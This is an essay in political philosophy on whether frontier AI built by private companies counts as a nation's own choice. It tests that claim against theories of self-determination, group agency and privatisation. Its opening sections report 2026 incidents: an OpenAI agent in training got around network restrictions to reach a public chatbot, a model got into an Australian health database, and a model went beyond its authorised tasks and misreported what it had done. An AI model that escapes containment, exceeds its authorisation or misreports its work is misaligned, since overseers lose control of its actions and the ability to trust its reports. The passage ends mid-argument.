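# Is Privately Built Frontier AI a People's Own Choice?

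## The sovereignty defence and the premise it depends on

Some people abroad object to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because they bear part of the risk and have no say in building it. The sovereignty defence is that each nation decides its own course of development. On this view, Americans should settle what American companies build in the United States, and the Chinese should do the same for Chinese companies in China. Governments have given much the same answer to foreign critics of their dams, reactors and use of forests.

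By late 2026 the objectors could point to a real incident. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, mentions that an experimental model from the American company OpenAI got into an Australian health system database. Australian voters had no say in whether OpenAI trained that model. Most governments also have little say through international bodies. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, cites a 2024 United Nations count, which found that seven wealthy states had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives and about a hundred states had joined none.

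If the defence works, it settles the dispute without anyone having to estimate how dangerous the systems are, because an outsider could be right about the danger and still have no claim. Its assumptions therefore matter a great deal, and one of them is that the nation has actually decided.

### Who decides the pace

Frontier AI has no fixed technical boundary. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defined it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A frontier system was one that took more than any before it, which in September 2024 meant about 10^26 operations. GPT-4 had taken roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, released a few years earlier. Belfield expected such training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, which would put them out of reach of universities, start-ups and open-source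 groups and leave regulators with only five to ten of the world's largest companies to regulate. That estimate is two years old, and it assumes that more compute will keep producing more capability. Chesterman (2026) still finds that a small number of private firms make the main decisions about "what is built, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when it is released".

In autumn 2026, outsiders got an unusually good view of how firms make such decisions. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training, meant to work offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, and that it then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further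 precautions in place.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. In internal tests the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks and had sometimes misreported what it had done. Rai reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had already released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber capabilities it rated "critical", meaning that with the right tools and access the model could find unknown vulnerabilities and work out attacks on secure systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI itself wrote the standard by which it released one model and held back the next.

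Its rival Anthropic made a similar decision on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, until January at the earliest. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had forced the decision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral", and according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* he presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

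Most of these were decisions to hold back, and many people abroad will have welcomed them. But a few people at each company still made them, and the same people could release in the spring a model they had shelved in September. Amodei thinks this should change. His essay traces the risks of AI to choices by "the people who build it, and the societies that govern it", and Diario TI reports his view that self-regulation is not enough, because a single firm that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants a law that would let regulators block releases and training runs. Such a request from the head of a frontier firm is decent evidence that no American regulator yet had that power.

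Governments also influence frontier AI. Chesterman points to American export controls on advanced chips, which limit who can train frontier systems, and to a Trump administration arrangement for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. That scrutiny is voluntary, though, and its benchmarking process is classified. The firms decide within limits that public authorities set and could tighten. They also receive government support, so "private" does not fully describe them.

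Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others, that the same is true of countries, and that they all therefore move faster than any of them thinks wise. If this is right, the overall speed of development results from many separate decisions, and it is hard to name anyone who chose it, let alone a nation. A defender could answer that a nation may choose a competitive economy and so make its results the nation's own, but this works only if the nation actually made that choice.

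### The right of peoples to self-determination

The defence takes much of its moral force from the established right of peoples to self-determination. The main legal text for that right is Article 1 of both the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1966. The article is identical in both covenants, so the United States and China have both ratified it, although the United States has ratified only the first covenant and China only the second.

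The first paragraph of Article 1 gives every people the right to self-determination, under which it may settle its own political status and "freely pursue" its economic, social and cultural development. The second lets a people dispose of its natural wealth and resources for its own ends, within its obligations under international law. The third obliges states to promote and respect the right to self-determination. AI models are not natural wealth in any ordinary sense, so anyone defending AI development under Article 1 has to rely on the words about economic development.

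In the Atlantic Charter of 1941, a statement of war aims, Roosevelt and Churchill declared their respect for "the right of all peoples to choose the form of Government" they would live under. *A Commentary on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* explains that the drafters of the United Nations Charter then treated self-determination as a principle, not yet a right, and coupled it with the equal rights of peoples as a basis for friendly relations among nations. The covenants later made it a right and placed it before all the others.

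Peoples hold the right to self-determination, and states owe the duties. *General Comment 12* (1984) follows this division in interpreting the right for the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the civil and political covenant. It gives a defender of AI development some support, because it requires states not to interfere in one another's internal affairs and thereby damage the exercise of the right. But the Committee also expects each state to describe the constitutional and political processes that "in practice allow the exercise of this right", and it complains that many states ignore the article in their reports or refer only to their election laws. That complaint is about reporting, and it would be a stretch to read it as a doctrine that elections are insufficient. Still, the Committee plainly regards the exercise of the right as something a state can be asked to show.

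Lawyers distinguish external from internal self-determination. External self-determination means that a people is free from foreign rule and settles its own political status and its place among other nations. Colonial rule is the standard violation. Internal self-determination means that a people governs itself within its own state. The United Nations Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD) drew this distinction in a general recommendation adopted on 8 March 1996. The Supreme Court of Canada considered both kinds in 1998, when it examined whether Quebec could leave Canada on its own decision. According to Toope (2017), the court held that neither Canadian constitutional law nor international law permitted this.

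Complaints about frontier AI hardly touch the external side. An Australian who objects to OpenAI's training runs is not proposing to govern Americans. The sovereignty defence therefore has to rely on the internal side, which CERD describes as the right of peoples to pursue their development "without outside interference". That phrase helps the defence, but CERD's next sentence links the right to every citizen's right to take part in public affairs, and CERD concludes that governments are to represent the whole population. CERD was writing about racial and ethnic exclusion, and its recommendations do not bind states as a treaty does, so they can't be expected to supply a rule about AI companies. But CERD does put protection from outsiders and participation by citizens within a single right, so anyone who invokes the protection should be able to point to some participation by citizens.

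### The argument in steps

In conversation the sovereignty defence is usually a single sentence ("that's for us to decide"). Written out, it has three premises:

1. A people may decide its own matters for itself.
2. The development of frontier AI in this country is this people's own choice. (The authorship premise.)
3. Frontier AI is a matter that a people may decide alone, although its effects reach outsiders. (The scope premise.)
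4. Therefore outsiders have no claim against that development.

Premise 1 restates Article 1 in plain words, and few critics of AI would deny it. The scope premise is open to serious doubt, since outsiders also belong to peoples with the same right. But a critic can grant it for the sake of argument and still question the authorship premise, which is the one at issue here.

A defender cannot simply drop the authorship premise. Premises 1 and 3 together imply that this people is entitled to decide about frontier AI alone. They do not imply that it has decided, or that a particular course of development deserves the respect owed to a people's decision. Consider a patient who has the right to refuse an operation. If she refuses, others must respect her refusal. But if the hospital cancels the operation without asking her, it cannot justify the cancellation by citing her right to refuse, even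 if everyone accepts that right. At first sight, the firms in the autumn cases are in much the same position as the hospital, because they made the decisions and the people's right is supposed to protect the result.

The authorship premise might still be true. Groups often act through agents, and theories of collective action are meant to explain when an agent's act counts as the group's. If the premise is false, that removes one reason for thinking outsiders have no claim, but it doesn't prove that they have one. Similarly, a stranger who learned that the hospital had never asked the patient would not gain the right to operate on her.

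### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose an Australian minister protests about the health database. OpenAI might answer that it may lawfully train whatever models it likes. The American government might answer that the regulation of American industry is its own affair. A newspaper columnist might answer that Americans have chosen to lead in AI and will not take instructions from Canberra. All three are saying "this is our business", and in a quick exchange they sound like one answer. But OpenAI is claiming a firm's freedom, the government a state's legal sovereignty, and the columnist a people's self-determination. Different parties may make these claims, and different facts would defeat them.

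Legal sovereignty belongs to the state. Its government can invoke it against other states, but companies and private citizens cannot do so on their own account. A rule of international law that binds the state, such as a treaty it has joined or a duty to prevent serious harm across its borders, can defeat a sovereignty claim, but a lack of popular approval cannot. China's government, for example, can assert legal authority over AI development in China whether or not Chinese citizens have ever had a competitive vote.

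Self-determination belongs to the people. A whole people cannot deal with other states directly, so its government usually speaks for it, and the two claims begin to merge. There are few formal ways to check what the government says. *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right* points out that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the two covenants are the only human rights treaties that proclaim the right, and that complaints can be brought under them only in limited ways. The claim to self-determination fails, at least as a defence of a particular course, if the people did not choose that course or had no working process for choosing it.

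A firm's freedom to develop and sell products, like an investor's freedom to fund them, is mainly a claim against the firm's own government under domestic law. An ordinary statute or a court order can limit it. Investors need not belong to the nation that is supposed to have chosen the development. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and that the company's value reached $2 trillion that day before settling at around $1.3 trillion. People in many countries can buy shares in a listed company, and their purchases reflect the profits they expect. Investors can also make the pace of development hard to reverse. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multi-year commitments.

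International texts reflect some of this separation. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, as Chesterman notes, UN member states committed to bringing their digital legislation into line with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. States can bind themselves, but they can do little to bind firms except through their own laws.

A government may therefore have a claim to sovereignty without a claim to self-determination. Washington could correctly tell the Australian minister that no treaty stops the United States from leaving the pace of frontier AI to its companies. The minister could accept this and still ask when Americans had decided to leave it to them.

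## When an act counts as a people's own

The minister's question assumes that more than 330 million people can decide something together and that an outsider can tell when they have. Philosophers disagree about both. Their theories mostly concern states, colonies and riots, and hardly ever companies, but they are the best available guide to whether the authorship premise could be true.

### Five relations to an act

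An act counts as a people's own when they decide on that act itself. Irish voters did this in May 2018, when they voted in a referendum to remove the constitutional ban on abortion.

A people authorises an act when it gives someone else the power to act for it within limits. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal distinguish direct authorisation through a democratic procedure from indirect authorisation, in which a directly authorised body delegates its power. Their example of delegation to a private body is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors compliance with humanitarian law under a mandate in the Geneva Conventions.

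Controlling an act means being able to steer whoever performs it. Margaret Thatcher's government brought the poll tax, a flat-rate local tax, to England in 1990. The British public did not design it, but mass protest, refusal to pay and the approach of an election led her successor to replace it in 1993.

Acquiescing in an act means only not opposing it. Few East Germans protested openly when their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who did risked prison. Benefiting from an act requires even less. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, considers a tourist in Brazil who relies on Brazilian law during her visit and would do equally well under Argentine law if Argentina annexed the country.

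Any of these relations can hold without the others. The British public controlled the poll tax in the end without having authored it. A person can also authorise something and then lose control of it. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit 2019) mentions the slave contract of ancient Rome, which a foreigner might enter more or less willingly to live in the city, and which put him in another man's power.

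A people's benefit from an act is the easiest relation to show, but it is the weakest evidence that the act is their own. Stilz calls people "takers" when they receive the benefits of their institutions and "makers" when they create and sustain those institutions. Americans who enjoy using a chatbot are takers, and their enjoyment is no evidence that they decided anything about how its developer trained it.

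### Whether a people can act at all

Philip Pettit and Christian List set out the standard theory of group agents in *Group Agency* (2011). In Pettit's summary, an agent is any system that forms fairly reliable representations of its surroundings and acts on them to reach its goals. A household robot that puts the furniture back every evening qualifies. A group qualifies if its members go along with a procedure for settling the group's goals and judgements, and then act as it requires. States do this through their legislatures, courts and ministries.

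The procedure matters because a group can't simply add up its members' opinions. Suppose three members of a health board vote on whether an organism is dangerous, whether it could escape, and whether both are true. Ann believes both, Ben believes only that it is dangerous, and Cara believes only that it could escape. Majorities then agree that the organism is dangerous and that it could escape, but a majority denies that both are true. The board contradicts itself even though each member is consistent. To act sensibly, it needs a further rule, such as voting on the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third. A people with no procedure may have majority opinions, but on this theory it does not act.

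Holly Lawford-Smith goes further in *Not in Their Name* (2019). She argues that a democratic state consists of its branches of government and the people they employ, about 300,000 in Australia, and that ordinary citizens are not members of it. She rejects three ways in which citizens might be members. If they regularly took part in decisions, for example through constant referendums, the state would have to follow every majority and would end up like the health board. She thinks joint commitment to what the state does fails too, because most citizens are committed only to vague things such as the rule of law, and not to particular policies such as separating migrant families at the border. She accepts that many citizens intend to play some part in their state, but she thinks so loose a group cannot weigh moral reasons and choose between options, as a responsible agent must.

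Lawford-Smith writes about blame, and concludes that state employees share it in proportion to their influence while citizens almost never do. One objection is that a postal clerk has no more influence over border policy than a taxpayer. She answers that the clerk, unlike the taxpayer, chose to join the state. That is a fair answer about blame, but it does less to show that citizens cannot be members of the state. A state might have a core that makes decisions and a wider membership that supports it and identifies with it, as many Americans do when they feel ashamed of their government.

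If Lawford-Smith is right, the authorship premise fails immediately, since a defender could say at most that the American state chose frontier AI. But the same premise would then fail for nearly everything else that anyone has called a nation's choice. It is fairer to test the premise against the views of philosophers who think that peoples can act.

### Institutions that citizens see as their own

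The political theorist Anna Stilz asks why colonial powers had to leave. She argues that bad government cannot be the whole reason, because people would also object to a foreign power that ruled them well. The lack of a vote cannot be the whole reason either. She imagines that France had overthrown Qaddafi in 2011 and then, after a referendum in which French and Libyans voted together, annexed Libya and given every Libyan full French rights. The annexation would still be wrong, she argues, even though everyone had a vote.

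On her view, the colonised lacked institutions they could see as their own work. Citizens can see their institutions this way under two conditions. The institutions must protect basic rights, including personal security, subsistence and the freedom to form and express political opinions. Citizens must also, by and large, actually affirm their political cooperation, and affirmation out of fear or indoctrination does not count.

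In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), Stilz calls this a shared political will. Citizens intend to cooperate in a common enterprise and endorse general policies for running it, which may include a rule for settling disagreements. She gives the example of academic hiring, where she often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to appoint but would rather lose the argument than have the dean overrule the department in favour of her own candidate. Similarly, a citizen who loses a vote may prefer that result to having an outsider impose the policy she voted for.

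This makes self-determination possible for large peoples who often disagree, but it ties citizens' will to institutions and leaves most particular decisions to follow from those institutions. The further a decision lies from anything the institutions have considered, the weaker its link to the citizens. Stilz also faces the objection that few people think of their state as a shared project. She answers that they might care a great deal if a foreign power annexed it. That may be true, but it shows that people value their country's independence, which they can do without having any view about what its companies do.

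Miller, another theorist of self-determination, objects that theories in this Kantian tradition are meant to do without national identities but tacitly rely on them to say who the "self" is. The objection matters less for frontier AI than for Catalonia or Quebec, since nobody in the dispute over AI doubts that there is an American people.

### The outvoted

Any account of collective choice must explain what a decision has to do with the people who voted against it. Rousseau held that a properly conducted majority vote reveals the general will, and that the losers were mistaken about what it was. Pettit finds this unbelievable, because the losers often have good reason to think that a faction won. He also rejects the idea that citizens consent to their state by staying in it, since nobody can be sure that another state will let them in.

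He replaces consent with control. A woman who spends too much on weekend trips might give a friend her passport and tell him to return it only with a week's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over on a Friday night, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because she set the terms. Citizens cannot each set private terms for the state, but they can share equally in a system that sets its terms.

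Control therefore has two parts, influence and direction. A man who walks into a junction waving his arms influences the traffic, while a police officer also directs it into a pattern. In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) requires popular influence to be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious. Roughly, this means that each citizen can contest decisions, that the influence rests on citizens' readiness to resist and not on the government's goodwill, and that electoral pressures and private lobbies don't distort it. The influence must also push the government in a direction acceptable to everyone who is prepared to live with others as equals.

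By Pettit's test, the control is strong enough if the losers can regard an unwelcome decision as tough luck. A homeowner whose property loses value through a zoning decision should be able to see the loss much as she would see storm damage, which would be hard if a developer had paid for the councillors' campaigns. Pettit offers this as a theory of when state power is legitimate, and he does not claim that control makes each law the citizens' own act. But a people that really steered the development of frontier AI could not easily disown it, so showing even this much control would help someone defending the view that the development was the people's own choice.

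In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), David Miller asks who should bear the cost of harm that groups cause. He imagines a factory run by its employees. Its process pollutes a river, and the majority votes against switching to a cleaner but more expensive one. Miller argues that the outvoted minority must share the cost of the damage, because they benefit from the enterprise and had a fair chance to influence its decisions. He calls this the cooperative practice model.

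His other model, the like-minded group, does not require a vote. When a mob wrecks a neighbourhood, he holds every member of the mob responsible, including those who only ran alongside and cheered. He says the same of white Southerners after the American Civil War, because they sustained the opinions behind racist violence by taking part in their community, even if some spoke against it. Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, replies that Black Southerners took part in the community too, so the model would make them responsible for violence against themselves. He adds that the shares of individual rioters may be unequal even if we can't work them out, and concludes that only individuals bear responsibility.

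One can doubt that the models fit nations without going that far. Ulaş (2011) argues in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations* that like-mindedness becomes too vague to cause anything as the group grows, and that the comparison between an employee-led business and a nation fails at several points. The like-minded model does seem unable to support the authorship premise, since on that model a general enthusiasm for technology would make every American answerable for every product launch. The employee-led factory is more promising because its workers held a vote.

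In Miller's argument, the outvoted workers share in the decision and therefore in the cost of the damage to the river. A columnist who says that Americans chose frontier AI in this sense must also accept that Americans owe something when an American model gets into an Australian health database.

### Four cases

None of these philosophers discusses all four of the cases below, so the verdicts come from applying their conditions.

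| | A law passes by a narrow majority | A junta sells the country's oil | A language changes through millions of private choices | A private laboratory releases a dangerous organism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit on group agents | The state acts | The state acts | No agent acts | The laboratory acts |
| Lawford-Smith | The state acts, without its citizens | The state acts, without its citizens | No agent acts | The laboratory acts |
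| Stilz | The people's own, if most citizens freely affirm their institutions | Not the people's own | Nobody's decision | The laboratory's own, unless shared institutions decided on the release |
| Pettit on control | Under the people's control, if the losers had an equal share in it | Outside the people's control | No will to control | Under the people's control only through a state that governs releases |
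| Miller | Winners and losers share responsibility | Citizens without a say do not share it | No vote or practice to share | The public shares responsibility only if it had a fair say |

For Stilz, Pettit and Miller, a law that passed by one vote still counts as the whole people's in some sense, though for different reasons. They would disagree if an industry had paid for the law. Pettit would immediately stop counting it as the people's, because private money would have distorted the citizens' influence. Stilz might continue to count it for a time, as long as most citizens still affirmed the institutions that passed it.

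A state run by a junta can be as much a group agent as any democracy, since its officers and officials follow procedures and pursue goals. If that state sells oil, the sale is an act of the state, but the people had no part in it. Sharing the revenue would benefit the citizens but would not make the sale their own act. Leif Wenar's explicit conditions for when a people can be said to approve such a sale also require more than a share of the money.

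The language case is harder to classify. Nobody decided that English speakers would stop saying "thou". Pettit contrasts the actions of a state, which have a will behind them, with the effects of an invisible hand, which have none. Yet few things belong to a people more fully than its language, so "their own" can evidently mean that they made it without choosing it. A spelling reform is different because somebody decides on it, even if one can argue about who. In 1996 the German-speaking countries agreed on new spelling rules. Voters in the state of Schleswig-Holstein rejected them in a referendum in 1998, and the state's parliament overruled the voters in 1999.

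A defender might say that an economy resembles a language, and that outsiders should respect what a people's many private choices produce. The comparison is partly apt if Rosenbacke and colleagues are right that no single actor chose the pace of AI. But outsiders leave a language alone because its speakers choose their own words and hardly anyone abroad is harmed. Neither reason applies to frontier AI. A defender who relies on the comparison also has to give up the claim that the nation decided.

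On every account, the release of a model is the laboratory's act, at least to begin with. The law may have permitted the release, but a permitted decision still belongs to whoever makes it. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a woman with four suitors, who get no vote on her choice even though it will affect their lives. It adds that Harvard turned down 35,315 applicants in 2016 and owed them no say in its admissions policy. Stilz uses these examples to limit the claims of outsiders, but they also show whose choices these are. American law let Harvard reject those applicants, but nobody would say that the American people rejected them.

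The people would have a stronger connection to the release if a public body had commissioned the organism, or had reviewed the plan with the power to stop it. Voters might also have chosen a system in which laboratories decide such things for themselves. Whether that would be enough depends partly on what a public can hand over to private parties, which theorists of privatisation dispute. Erman and Furendal, writing about firms that help to make the rules for AI, find no authorisation of this kind and conclude that such firms represent only themselves. It would be odd if companies that nobody had authorised to write rules for others had been authorised to set the pace of AI development on a nation's behalf.

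### Peoples without elections

China has no competitive national elections, so it matters whether a people can determine its own course without them. Stilz thinks it can. A people might freely agree that a particular monarch is wise and good at interpreting its shared commitments, and leave daily decisions to him. On her view, if his decisions are reasonable interpretations of those commitments, his subjects are as self-determining as the citizens of a democracy. She points out that many churches, schools and businesses are run this way and that their members really accept it.

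But she requires that the people be able to deliberate and dissent freely, and that they have some way to withdraw the monarch's authority, such as a procedure for amending the constitution. In a society without modern means of coercion, the possibility of rebellion might be enough. Stilz still thinks justice gives us a reason to prefer democracy, because equal votes express the equal status of citizens, but she doesn't think outsiders may force it on a legitimate state.

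The American political philosopher John Rawls reached a similar position in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He described "decent" peoples that are not liberal democracies but respect basic human rights, follow an idea of the common good and do not attack others. They have what he called a decent consultation hierarchy, in which citizens take part as members of groups and bodies representing those groups advise the government. At some stage the groups can express dissent, and officials must reply conscientiously. Rawls thought liberal peoples should accept such a people as an equal. He distinguished it from a benevolent absolutism, which respects human rights but gives its subjects no meaningful part in political decisions. Rawls allowed even an absolutism to defend itself against attack but did not count it as well ordered.

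Pettit asks for more. His sketch of popular control includes open, periodic and competitive elections, safeguards against a moneyed elite, independent auditors, and contestation in the courts, the media and the streets. He and Rawls disagree partly because Pettit is concerned with what a state owes its own citizens, and Rawls with what liberal peoples owe to others. In a footnote, Pettit says his objection to theories of a shared will does not affect Stilz's use of the idea in international justice.

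The absence of elections would therefore not by itself defeat a Chinese claim to self-determination over AI. Defenders of the claim would have to show that Chinese citizens can criticise the policy without fear, that officials answer the criticism, and, on Stilz's account, that the people can withdraw the authority they gave. Censorship and the ban on opposition parties make this hard to show. The American case starts with an advantage because Americans can speak, organise and vote, but it is hard to connect those freedoms with what the companies do.

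### The minimum

Leaving aside Lawford-Smith, who thinks citizens almost never share in the acts of their state, one can put together a minimum that Stilz, Pettit and Miller could accept for an act of a people:

1. The people has a working procedure for deciding matters of this kind, and most of its members accept that procedure.
2. Members can find out what is at stake and object without fear, and those who lose had a fair chance to influence the result.
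3. The procedure reached the act in question. The people decided on it, gave someone a mandate that covers it, or effectively steers whoever carries it out.
4. The people can change its mind and make the change count.

List and Pettit's theory supports only the need for a procedure and for a connection between that procedure and the act, because it explains how a group acts but leaves open whether its members are free. Stilz explicitly requires the power to reverse a decision, and Pettit's idea of control implies it. Miller does not make it a separate condition, but the workers in his factory could presumably vote again.

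Acquiescence and benefit are not on the list. Miller gives weight to benefit only together with a fair say, and silence could serve as tacit consent only under special conditions. The minimum is also weaker than endorsement, which requires a positive decision for a specific course. A people could meet the minimum through a broad mandate or steady control, without ever voting on a particular model.

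A company cannot meet these conditions on the public's behalf by improving its own procedures. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that internal rules, appeals and review boards can make private power less arbitrary but cannot supply public authorisation. For frontier AI in the United States, the third condition is the most in doubt. People who say that Americans chose this course have to identify the decision that covered it, and they usually point to voters' choice of free enterprise.

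## The argument that voters chose free enterprise

Americans never voted on whether to build frontier AI, and a defender of the authorship premise can reply that they did not have to. They had already made a more general decision, to leave invention to private people, and the AI companies are acting under it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A people may choose an economic order that leaves invention to private parties.
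2. Americans have chosen such an order, through their Constitution and their statutes.
3. What firms do within that order inherits its authority.
4. Therefore privately built frontier AI is the American people's own choice.

This argument improves on the columnist's slogan because it explains why, although there was no vote on AI, none was needed. It also resembles Stilz's account of citizens who endorse a rule for settling disagreements and then accept results they dislike. If the decisions of a legislature that a people set up can count as its own, perhaps the results of a market it set up can too.

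Premise 1 is hard to deny. If a people's right to pursue its economic development covers adopting a five-year plan, it presumably also covers adopting a patent system.

There is decent evidence for premise 2. The US Constitution lets Congress grant patents, bars the states from impairing contracts and obliges the government to pay for private property it takes. Section 230 of the Communications Act, passed in 1996, is closer to the subject. It declares a policy of preserving a free market for the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". In Europe the link to voters is sometimes more direct. The Lisbon Treaty commits the European Union to a "highly competitive social market economy", and Irish voters approved the treaty in a referendum in October 2009, having rejected it the year before.

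Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in a 1905 dissent that a constitution is not intended to embody a particular economic theory. Since the late 1930s the Supreme Court has mostly agreed and let legislatures regulate business as they see fit. So Americans have a market economy whose rules a legislature may tighten at any time. Voters may also have chosen small government and got privatised government instead. The Constitutionalist's *Small Versus Privatized Government* (2020) quotes an essay in which the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli separates small government, an old American ideal, from privatised government, in which federal spending rises and contractors do more of the work.

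The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the best case for it comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that freedom is valuable largely because nobody can foresee what people will do with it. A people that approved each invention separately would not have a free economy. On this view, it doesn't matter that Americans chose private enterprise long before anyone had heard of a large language model, because they chose it partly to get things nobody had heard of. A defender can add a legal point from *Democratic Construction of Inherently Sovereign Functions*, which describes a state that delegates everything except its power to delegate. Even then, one could trace every function back to the sovereign.

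### What a permission makes one's own

Premise 3 relies on an ambiguous word, "authority". When a firm acts lawfully, courts enforce its contracts, the police protect its buildings, and its critics may not shut it down by force. If "authority" means only this legal protection, premise 3 is true. But the conclusion requires that the firm's act become the people's act, and legal protection doesn't make it so.

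Legal smoking is not a national project, and neither is Harvard's admissions policy. Alcohol is a harder test because Americans explicitly chose to permit it. In 1933 they repealed Prohibition through a constitutional amendment that state conventions ratified. But they chose only to permit alcohol, and nobody attributes a particular distillery's recipe to the American people.

Choosing free enterprise also does not settle how free the enterprise should be. Since 1962 American drug companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is both safe and effective before they may sell it, and few people would say that this ended free enterprise. If the Australian minister demanded that Washington nationalise its technology companies, an American could fairly answer that his country has chosen private enterprise. That answer would not be a good objection to a licensing rule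 for frontier models, because American private enterprise already operates under licences for drugs, airliners and reactors.

A permission can also be too old to cover a later use. Furendal (2024) gives an example in *Collective ownership of AI*. Programmers have answered one another's questions on the forum Stack Overflow since 2008. The company later sold AI developers access to the answers, and when contributors complained, it pointed to a clause in its terms of service that made the answers its property. Furendal thinks the contributors could reasonably reply that many of them had agreed to the terms without knowing that anyone could use their answers this way.

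Voters are better off than those contributors in one respect, because a legislature can revise a permission, while a contributor could not easily take back her answers. The defender will also say that the clause was an ordinary contract, whereas free enterprise is deliberately open-ended. That seems right for unforeseen products, but it is much less convincing for an unforeseen danger to everyone. The same voters kept governments with the power to protect public safety, so they evidently did not mean to leave every danger to inventors' judgement.

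### Acting in the people's name

Two recent theories of privatisation deal with what a private party would have to do to act in a people's name. Cordelli sets out one of them in *The Privatized State* (2020), where she argues that a privatised government cannot rule legitimately. She starts from Kant's idea that people are free when they can pursue their own ends without depending on somebody else's one-sided will. In her view, private judgements about what people owe each other are one-sided even when the person judging means well. Only a representative state can make such judgements on behalf of all.

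Alexander Volokh, a legal scholar and critic of Cordelli's book, sets out her test for acting in another's name in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026). The principal must have validly authorised the act, and the act must fall within the authorised domain. The agent must do it intentionally and for reasons the role does not exclude. The domain depends on a reasonable reading of what the principal understood at the time, or on the principal's later review or ratification. Cordelli's example is WorkOpts, a welfare contractor that had to serve 1,200 recipients a year and place at least 10% of them in jobs. Its parent company also required an 8% profit, and caseworkers drastically cut the time they spent on each person. The managers met their contracts on paper, but Cordelli denies that they provided welfare in the government's name, because they interpreted their duties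 in the light of the profit target.

A frontier laboratory that decides to train its next model is further from the public than WorkOpts was, because no public body asked it to train the model. The domain condition also makes the old-permission objection more precise. Anyone who holds that the Constitution or the 1996 statute covers frontier AI has to show either that Americans understood at the time that their permission reached that far, or that they have ratified that reach since.

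In *The Privatized State* (2024), a reply to critics that shares its title with her book, Cordelli adds two cases that bear on AI. In the first, someone who depends on a philanthropist gains options from the gifts, but what she can do with her life still depends on another person's discretion. Having ten benefactors would make it easier to escape a bad one, but she would still depend on the discretion of others. By the same reasoning, competition among AI companies would give customers better choices without making the industry's course a public decision. In the second case, lawmakers have a mandate to pass a law that creates 1,000 jobs, and they pass such a law because donors have promised them favours. The law matches the people's mandate, but Cordelli says the lawmakers carried out the donors' will. So a company's decision to pause training does not become the public's decision just because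 most of the public would want a pause.

In the other theory, set out in *Reclaiming the Public* (2024), the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that public institutions act in citizens' name, which makes citizens answerable for the institutions' decisions. Officials act in citizens' name by deferring to a shared public point of view, as members of a practice that politicians can guide and change. Dorfman and Harel argue in *The Case Against Privatization* (2012) that a private person who happens to do what the state ordered has not carried out the state's order, and that the act is not attributable to the state.

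Neither theory was built for frontier AI. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, defines privatisation as private provision of something that government typically supplies, and no government trained frontier models and then handed the work to OpenAI. Cordelli's main concern is the power to fix people's rights and duties, whereas a training run changes the risks they face. Dorfman and Harel set aside the decisions of owners and contracting parties, such as a landowner who decides who may enter. So neither theory shows that the laboratories act illegitimately. But Dorfman and Harel's reason for the exemption counts against premise 3. They exempt landowners because landowners do not claim to speak for everybody, whereas the free-enterprise argument includes the claim that the companies speak for everybody.

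Volokh doubts that anyone can act in a whole people's name. He argues that citizens differ too much, so representative government acts for them but never in their name. If he is right, the authorship premise fails for laws as well as AI models, much as it did on Lawford-Smith's view.

Volokh also finds a gap in Dorfman and Harel's theory that a defender of AI companies could use. They accept independent agencies, such as election commissions, that politicians cannot direct, because the polity chose to free them from political control. Volokh sees no clear limit to this exception. A defender could say that Americans likewise chose to free AI companies from political control, perhaps because companies know more about AI than politicians do. This is a better argument than simply appealing to free enterprise. But a statute creates an independent agency, gives it a purpose and sets out how its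 members are chosen, and no American statute gave Anthropic the job of deciding how fast AI should advance.

### The power to step in, and the case of cars

Volokh replies that everything in the private sector is open to political correction because politicians "can pass a statute to fix it". A people that can stop a company at any time arguably controls it, and in Pettit's theory control is a form of popular power.

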